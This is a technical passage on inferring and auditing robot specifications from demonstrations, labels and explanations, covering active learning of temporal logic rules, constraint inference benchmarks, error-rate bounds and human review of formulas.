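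Each answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, so finding the right one among N formulas with different meanings takes at most N − 1 questions. That limit is too high to be practical when N is in the millions, but most answers eliminate far more than one formula. If each answer halved the list, 22 questions would be enough to narrow four million candidates to one.

In the paper's example, a service robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another:

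G(pickup ⇒ X(¬pickup U deliver))

The user accepts a trace with a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. Asked whether anything required is missing, the user explains that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program turns this hint into G(pickup ⇒ F deliver) and searches the formulas consistent with it first. Later, the program compares its hypothesis, that every pickup must have some later delivery, with a rival, which is the true rule. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" separates them because it satisfies the hypothesis, with one delivery following both pickups, but violates the true rule. The user rejects the trace, so the program adopts the true rule as its hypothesis. The program needs 16 labels in total with the hint, including the first two, and 20 without it.

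Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules with a simulated teacher that always answered correctly. The questions could be about any sequence of events for 20 rules, but were limited to sequences possible in one of four small simulated worlds for the other 16. The program started with ten labelled traces and had up to 5.1 million candidates. It found a formula equivalent to the true rule in every run, after an average of 6.2 further questions when sequences were unrestricted and 2.5 when they were limited to the simulated worlds.

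The lower number has a drawback. Within a simulated world, more formulas accept the same possible traces, so the program stops with more of them untested. It returned the true formula in 85 of 100 unrestricted runs but in only 30 of 80 runs within the worlds. Its other answers were right for the world they were learned in, but some may be wrong elsewhere. If the rule has to work in more than one building, the questions should include sequences that can't happen in the first one.

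Finishing the comparison also helps. A faster version compared the hypothesis with only three rivals in each round and stopped if none of them led to a question. This saved fewer than four questions on average, but the program found the right rule in as few as 40 of the 80 runs in the simulated worlds. Starting with the most similar rivals worked badly for unrestricted sequences, because the most similar formulas were often the same rule written differently.

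The tested rules were short, and the program knew their length to within one symbol. The drying rule, in this logic, is

G(blue ⇒ ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow))

The rule has nine symbols by the paper's count, two more than the longest rule tested. Listing all formulas of up to nine symbols with only three event types produced 31.4 million candidates and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. For longer rules, an observer could take the best candidates from her earlier search and ask only about those, instead of listing every formula. The scoring example left rule B with a probability of 88% and rule C with 12%, and one label on a trace that satisfies B and violates C would be enough to decide between them.

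### Choosing where a demonstration starts and ends

Labels are less useful for finding the edge of a forbidden region in continuous space, since few people can say whether a robot arm may bend its elbow 43 degrees or only 41. Demonstrations show the edge directly, but only if the path reaches it. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose start and goal positions that make this likely.

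They represent the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty at every point. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Each round has five steps:

1. Use the KKT conditions to find where the existing demonstrations press against the boundary, and in which direction the boundary faces there.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to those points.
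3. Draw several plausible constraints ĝ from it. On the boundary of each, find the point x where the process is least certain:

   x* = arg max over x of Var[g(x) | data], such that ĝ(x) = 0

4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary near x*.
5. Record the demonstration and add it to the data.

If the forbidden region bulges outwards at x*, the start and goal should be on either side of the bulge, so the path has to bend around it. If the boundary curves inwards, they should lie on a line pointing in the direction the boundary faces. Since the observer doesn't know the shape, the method tries both placements.

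Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped region, their method misclassified 0.8% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 5.8% for random choices. For a wheeled robot and three other regions, the error fell from 2.1% with random choices to 0.04% with their method, from 0.9% to 0%, and from 5.1% to 0.4%. The smallest relative improvement was for a rectangle, from 3.1% to 2.4%, presumably because a smooth function fits corners badly. Their method also did better with a real seven-jointed arm, but they give no error rate because the arm has too many possible positions to sample well.

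These percentages include many easy points far from any boundary, and they count a safe point marked unsafe the same as an unsafe point marked safe. The demonstrations were also ideal, since a program computed each one as a locally optimal path for a known cost function.

Choosing a start and goal is itself risky because the observer doesn't yet know where the forbidden region is. In these tests, a start or goal had to be safe under the sampled constraint, but its probability of being safe under the Gaussian process could be as low as 55%, and in some cases 30%. (The printed condition has the wrong sign and, read literally, requires the probability of being unsafe to be at least that high, so anyone implementing the method should check it.) Such low probabilities are acceptable in a simulator. With a real forklift, the driver must be free to refuse a starting point, and the observer should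 record the refusal because it is also evidence about the boundary.

### Demonstrations, labels and explanations compared

| Ask for | Cost | Risk | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | Someone has to perform the task, perhaps in a rebuilt setting | Real, if the informative route runs beside a hazard | Which cheaper routes the demonstrator rejects, and where boundaries lie |
| A label | Usually seconds per trace | None, if the trace is simulated | Whether one trace is acceptable, even if nobody would ever perform it |
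| An explanation | A sentence or two, plus translation into a formula | No physical risk, but an error can hide the true rule | Which events matter and why, including any the vocabulary lacks |

A label from someone who is right 95% of the time changes the odds between two rules by a factor of 19. The robot's two-step detour changed the odds by a factor of 404 if β was 3, but only 3.7 if β was 0.5. Demonstrations from a reliable expert can therefore be stronger evidence than labels, but labels are better if the observer doesn't know how reliable the demonstrator is. The observer also doesn't need to know the reward or which routes were open to learn from a label.

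Asking people to label behaviour is the safest way to learn about violations. The method of Zhang and colleagues assumes that any imagined path with a higher reward than the demonstrated one must be forbidden. Showing a person an animation of such a path and asking whether it is forbidden would test that assumption without endangering anyone.

Explanations only modestly reduce the number of labels needed. When Roy and Huang's program used correct hints about the kind of rule to restrict its search, it needed 10% fewer labels for unrestricted sequences and 16% fewer within the simulated worlds, or about two labels per rule. When the hints were wrong, it found the right rule in only 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs within the worlds. With wrong hints about specific events, it succeeded in only 58 of 100 unrestricted runs. When it used wrong hints only to decide which rivals to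 compare first, it still found every rule. An observer should therefore use explanations to order her questions, but not to rule out candidates.

Explanations are still worth asking for at the start, because they can reveal a term missing from the observer's vocabulary. If someone says "it has to dry off first", the observer learns that it needs a term for the brown tiles. It could not have learned this from any number of labels or demonstrations in the old vocabulary.

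### Teachers who make mistakes

Roy and Huang leave human teachers and wrong labels to future work. Their program deletes every formula that disagrees with a label, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the true rule. A person who mislabels 5% of traces has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 labels. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to 11% if the mistakes are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the question will give the same wrong answer each time.

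It is better to keep every candidate rule and adjust its probability after each label. If 5% of labels are wrong, the observer multiplies a rule's probability by 0.95 when the rule agrees with the label and by 0.05 when it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The true rule can then recover from a wrong label, though this takes a few more questions.

The questions may also be hard for a person to answer. The shortest trace that separates two formulas is often strange, such as a pickup and a delivery at the same instant, or a run in which nothing happens. A simulated teacher works out the answer from its formula, but a person may have no opinion. The observer should accept "I don't know" and look for a more natural trace that separates the same two formulas. If the teacher answers "I don't know" to every such trace, the teacher's rule may not cover the difference, and someone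 has to decide how to extend it.

Thinking about the examples can also change people's minds about the rule. Repeating one or two early questions at the end would reveal this. If the answers differ, the observer should ask which one reflects the rule the teacher now wants, and check the other early labels.

Requested demonstrations have a similar weakness. A driver who knows that a robot will learn from her may keep an extra half metre from a ledge to show clearly that the robot should avoid it. A method that assumes she took the shortest safe path will then place the boundary half a metre too far from the ledge. The observer can estimate this margin by first asking her to drive around an obstacle whose edge they both know.

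## Checking an inferred specification before relying on it

An inferred specification can reject acceptable behaviour or accept unacceptable behaviour, and many checks detect only one of these errors. Suppose an observer has 100 labelled traces from the gridworld. The robot behaved acceptably in 80 of them, including 30 in which it stayed dry and recharged without visiting a brown tile. In the 20 unacceptable traces it recharged while wet, although in 6 of them it had visited a brown tile before it went into the water.

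| Rule | Acceptable traces rejected (of 80) | Unacceptable traces accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 20 |
| Visit brown before every recharge | 30 | 6 |
| After touching blue, recharge only if brown came at some point | 0 | 6 |
| The drying rule | 0 | 0 |

Held-out demonstrations are recordings that the observer sets aside before the inference and uses only for testing. Demonstrators usually follow the rule, so these recordings fill in only the first column. They would expose "visit brown before every recharge", but the other three rules get a perfect score, including the one that accepts everything. Collecting more safe recordings and counting how many an inferred rule accepts will never reveal a missing prohibition.

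For the second column she needs unacceptable traces. She can collect labelled violations, ask an expert to judge invented traces, or simulate alternatives to what the demonstrator did. To simulate them, she plans the best route that the inferred rule allows and compares it with the held-out recordings. If the rule allows a four-step route but a skilled demonstrator keeps taking six steps, the rule may be missing a ban. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument for their imagined violations. It is just as uncertain here when the demonstrator or the model is imperfect, so she should ask someone about the shorter route before forbidding it.

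### Logical checks

Logical checks need no recordings, so it makes sense to do them first. The observer starts by using a solver to find a trace that satisfies the rule. The search should include only traces that are possible on the map. In a simulated office, Roy and Huang found formulas that require the robot to start on a labelled tile. Some sequence of labels satisfies such a formula, but no actual run does, because the robot always starts elsewhere.

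She then asks for a possible trace that breaks the rule. If there is none, the rule is trivially true on that map, so passing tests there is no evidence that the rule is right. The drying rule, for example, is trivially true on a map without water. She can also delete each clause in turn and look for a trace on which the verdict changes. A clause that never changes a verdict on this map needs testing on another one.

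An observer who already has some requirements needs to run two more searches. The first is for a trace that finishes the task while satisfying both the inferred rule and her known requirements. If there is none, the requirements conflict. The second is for a trace that satisfies the inferred rule but breaks a known requirement. This search finds one for the drying rule, because a dry robot can walk through lava without violating it. She can fix that by adding the lava ban by hand.

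These searches are routine for rules about a few tile colours. For rules with numbers and time windows, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives a method for the first search, provided the windows are bounded.

### Rehearsing on a known rule

The observer doesn't know the true rule, so she can test her inference procedure on a rule she does know. She picks one about as long as the rule she inferred, simulates a demonstrator who follows it in the same world, generates as many recordings as she has of the real demonstrator, and runs the inference on them. If the procedure can't recover the rule she picked, she has little reason to trust what it inferred from the real recordings.

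Researchers test their methods in much the same way, but some score the results more strictly than others. Roy and Huang count a success only if the inferred formula is logically equivalent to the true one, or equivalent on every trace possible in the simulated world. Shah and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between inferred and true rules. An inferred rule can have a high similarity score despite a serious omission. If similarity means the share of clauses in common, a rule that includes nine of ten clauses but lacks the ban on touching people also scores 90%.

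For forbidden regions, the usual score is the overlap between the true and inferred regions. Zhang and colleagues' average of 0.71 in four mazes depends on two choices. Because methods score positions on different scales, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest inferred cost as forbidden for every method. The overlap therefore measures whether a method ranks the right positions as the worst, but not whether it can determine how large the forbidden region should be. They also computed the overlap for a stationary robot, which leaves out the states in which the robot is moving too fast to avoid the obstacle.

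### What violation rates measure

A more practical test is to train an agent under the inferred constraint and count how often it breaks the true one. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the share of runs in which the agent breaks the true constraint and the reward it collects before its first violation. The benchmark includes five simulated robots and a highway simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The table gives some results for three methods. One subtracts a learned penalty from the reward, another is the neural loop of Malik and colleagues, and the third, introduced with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution over constraints.

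| Task | Penalty: violations, reward | Neural loop: violations, reward | Distribution: violations, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%, 3,480 | 40%, 3,020 | 0%, 3,810 |
| Walker | 0%, 28 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14%, −19.3 | 31%, 1.0 | 24%, −0.9 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 19%, −17.0 | 41%, 2.2 | 31%, 4.6 |

A low violation rate can mean that the agent does little of its task. On the highway, the penalty method had the fewest violations but by far the lowest reward. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, a policy that imitated the expert spent 0.1% of its time in forbidden regions but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

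A violation rate can also reflect errors in the controller as well as errors in the inferred rule. In a rehearsal, the observer can separate them by also running an agent with the true rule. In Zhang and colleagues' zigzag maze, a planner that used the true map still spent 6.0% of its time in forbidden regions because the controller cut corners, so much of the 9.3% under the inferred constraint may have the same cause. In the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, the planner with the true map had no violations, so the 8.0% under the inferred constraint probably comes from errors in the constraint.

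She should also run an agent with no rule. If it doesn't break the true rule either, the test can't show that the inferred rule does anything. The benchmark's designers chose its limits by experiment so that an unconstrained agent would tend to exceed them. This makes the test informative but leaves out rules that seldom affect behaviour, which are the hardest to infer.

The benchmark counts runs that contain a violation, while Zhang and colleagues count violating steps, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah result of 54.3 violating steps per 1,000 could mean a brief violation in every run, or one run in 18 spent entirely in the forbidden region.

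The benchmark's demonstrators are also easier to learn from than people. They are agents trained with the true constraint, and in the main tests the designers discarded every run that broke it. As the share of HalfCheetah demonstrations containing violations rose from 20% to 50% to 80%, the agents trained on them broke the constraint more often. The neural loop performed best, but it also got much worse at 80%. The highway rules are simple too. The minimum gap is 20 metres at any speed, whereas the gaps real drivers leave vary with speed.

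### Changing the layout and the dynamics

An agent with a wrong rule can behave perfectly on a map where the error makes no difference. If every charger is behind a row of brown tiles, a robot with no drying rule will never recharge wet. The observer should move the tiles, the starting point and the chargers, preferably one at a time so that she can tell which change caused a failure. She should also change the brakes or the load, because a learned constraint can forbid states from which only the demonstrator's machine was bound to fail.

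Anyone using an inferred specification needs to check both violations and task completion in each new environment. In Malik and colleagues' tests, counting violations alone didn't reveal which transferred constraints were too strict.

The benchmark adds random noise to its robots' movements and finds that the methods generally still work until the noise gets large. But the methods also learned in the noisy environment, so this doesn't test whether a constraint learned in one environment works in another.

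*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, does test robots in environments that are new to them. It measures the Hausdorff distance between the robot's path and a human's, which is the farthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. This is reasonable for checking that a robot goes where a person would, but it ignores the order in which the robot visits places. If the human visits blue, brown and then yellow, and the robot covers the same tiles but visits yellow before brown, the distance is zero even though the robot recharged while it was wet.

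### How many traces a guarantee takes

Suppose a rule gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of all traces. The probability that it nevertheless agrees with P independent, correctly labelled traces is

(1 − ε)^P

A rule that misjudges 5% of traces has less than a 1% chance of passing 90 randomly chosen tests, so an observer whose rule passes all 90 can rule out an error rate above 5% with 99% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes 46,050 traces, or about 64 hours of labelling at five seconds each. Even that rate would mean 20 wrong verdicts a day for a fleet that makes 200,000 trips a day.

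Roy and Huang prove a slightly simpler version. With probability at least 1 − δ, either some test disagrees with the rule or its error rate is at most

ln(1/δ) / P

Solving for P gives 93 and 46,052 traces for the same two cases. The theorem is correct but slightly overestimates the number of traces needed, because the proof replaces (1 − ε)^P with exp(−εP), which is a little larger.

Both versions require the observer to fix the rule before drawing the test traces. If the rule fails and she repairs it, she needs new traces. If she tests ten rules on the same traces and keeps one that passes, the chance of keeping a bad one can be up to ten times as high, and she needs 135 traces instead of 90 for the same confidence.

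The test traces must also come from the same distribution as the traces the specification will be applied to. Roy and Huang's experiments show how much this matters. They tested formulas from the version of their method that compares only three rivals in each round and often stops too early. When the tests were random sequences of events, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, where an agent acting at random produced the tests, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas and 300 exposed 21.

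This is consistent with the theorem, because the formulas that escaped detection were wrong on at most 0.2% of the random agent's runs. But a trained agent delivers a passenger or finishes an errand in nearly every run, which a random agent rarely does, so it may often reach the situations where those formulas are wrong.

A useless rule can also have a low overall error rate. If only 1% of the test traces are unacceptable, a rule that accepts everything has an error rate of 1% and a 40% chance of passing 90 tests. The observer should therefore test separately how often the rule accepts unacceptable traces and how often it rejects acceptable ones. If it rejects 90 out of 90 unacceptable traces, she can be 99% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those. With the same confidence, a perfect score on AutoSpec's 24 held-out unsafe code traces would have ruled out only miss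 rates above about 17%.

If a reviewer mislabels 5% of traces, even a perfect rule has a 99% chance of disagreeing with at least one of 90 labels, so the observer should have someone else look at every disagreement before she changes the rule.

### Bounding the loss instead of the error rate

An error rate counts a harmless mistake the same as a disastrous one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how much worse a robot's policy could be than the best one. If R is the demonstrator's true reward, the loss from using policy π is

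loss(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

The observer doesn't know R, so the method considers many possibilities:

1. Draw many rewards at random, each in proportion to how probable it is given the demonstrations.
2. For each reward, compute the loss of the robot's policy as if that reward were the true one.
3. Sort the losses and take one near the top as the bound.

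The method bounds the 95th percentile of the loss with 95% confidence by taking the 961st smallest of 1,000 sampled losses. The 950th is the simplest estimate, and the extra eleven places allow for sampling error. The calculation assumes independent draws, but the sampling method takes small steps from one reward to the next, so its draws are correlated and the real confidence is somewhat lower.

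Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random gridworlds. With a single demonstration, the bound on the loss averaged 0.94, and it held in about 98% of cases. An older bound gave 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With their reward scaling and discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound is uninformative without far more data.

They also used one demonstration of collision-free driving to rank three policies: one that drove safely, one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. The new bound ranked them in that order, from best to worst. A worst-case bound based on how often each policy visited each lane or had a collision ranked the safe policy last. The safe policy preferred the right-hand lane, while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and under the worst-case bound this difference could count as worse than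 the collisions.

The same idea works for specifications if the observer replaces the loss with a violation rate. In the scoring example, rule B had a probability of 88% and rule C had 12%. Suppose the robot never breaks B but would break C in 30% of runs. The average violation rate is 3.6%, but the 95th percentile is 30% because C has more than a 5% chance of being the real rule.

The bound's accuracy depends on the demonstrator model and the list of candidate rules. When the demonstrators in the gridworlds took a random action 20% of the time, a rationality coefficient of 50 often made the bound too low, while values from just above 1 up to 10 gave accurate bounds. If the true rule isn't on the list, the bound will omit the harm from breaking it, however many samples are drawn.

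Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, test the robot itself. Their test, which they compare to a driving test, is a short, fixed set of questions that any robot can take. They look for the smallest set that keeps both the probability of passing a misaligned robot and the probability of failing an aligned one below chosen limits. A robot counts as aligned if, from every state, its policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most a set amount under the human's reward.

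A test can provably establish that a robot is exactly aligned if the robot always maximises some reward, that reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows, and the robot answers questions about its reward or its preferences between trajectories. Watching the robot's actions is not enough in general, since it might do something harmful too rarely for anyone to see. If the tester can design the test environments, the robot's full policies in two of them can establish alignment across infinitely many others.

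The tester needs a source of correct answers. Brown and colleagues suggest that a person who can't write down her reward could have it inferred and then use it to generate the test. That is risky when the test is meant to check the inference itself, because a robot trained on a mistaken rule will pass a test built from the same mistake. The answers should instead come from people or from requirements that nobody inferred.

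### Can people check a formula by reading it?

A common argument for formal specifications is that people can read them and catch mistakes. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. Each person saw 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, they decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some satisfying plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

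People judged 45% of the specifications correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50%. People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. This is the worse bias for a safety review, because the reviewer's job is to find the specifications that allow something bad.

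Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The task was hard because people had to reason about every possible plan. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, but they too found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

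Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable, none tested the claim on anyone but its authors. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to improve people's performance at checking specifications, but this didn't solve the problem.

Siu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, or showing example runs alongside the formula. They haven't tested either idea, but both seem sensible. An observer can also ask mostly about single traces, choosing those on which the inferred rule and its closest alternatives disagree. She can include a few deliberately broken rules in the review as well. If the reviewers approve a third of those, their approval of the inferred rule is weak evidence that it is valid.

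### Auditing the drying rule

Suppose the inference returned the third rule in the table at the start of this section:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ P brown)

This formula requires a robot that has been in water to have visited brown before recharging, but not necessarily after the water. The mistake is realistic because the formula has eight symbols and the true rule has ten, so a penalty for length favours the shorter formula until the demonstrations include enough evidence about order.

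The observer starts with the logical checks. The solver finds a trace that satisfies the rule and reaches the charger, and another that breaks it, so the rule is neither impossible nor trivial. It also finds a trace that satisfies the rule but goes through lava, so the observer adds the lava ban.

The held-out demonstrations all satisfy the inferred rule. They always will if the demonstrators keep the true rule, because every trace that satisfies the true rule also satisfies the inferred one. She then asks for labelled wet recharges. If one in ten of them includes an earlier visit to brown, a set of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one that the inferred rule wrongly accepts. Because the set might contain none, she also builds a map on which the robot passes brown, then water, then the charger. A robot that follows the inferred rule goes straight through and recharges while wet,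 and the expert watching the simulation objects.

She labels that trace unacceptable and repeats the inference, which now returns the true rule. Other results would have called for other actions:

| Sign of failure | What to do |
|---|---|
| No possible trace satisfies the rule and reaches a charger | Look for a conflict or a map without brown tiles, and have someone decide what a wet robot should do there |
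| The rule rejects a held-out demonstration | Ask whether the run was acceptable. If it was, add it to the data and repeat the inference; if not, record the mistake |
| The rule accepts a labelled wet recharge | Compare its labels with those of acceptable traces. If they are identical, add the missing word to the vocabulary; if not, search again with this trace included |
| The rule allows a much shorter route than skilled demonstrators take | Ask an expert whether that route is acceptable, and check that the demonstrators could have taken it |
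| The agent keeps the rule but never recharges | Look for a rule that is too strict, then try the same agent with a rule known to be right |
| The rule works on the old map but fails on a new one | Replace coordinates with tile colours, and collect demonstrations on both maps |
| Reviewers approve a deliberately broken version | Disregard their approval and have them label traces instead |

After any repair, she repeats the logical checks and draws new test traces, because the old ones have already influenced the rule.
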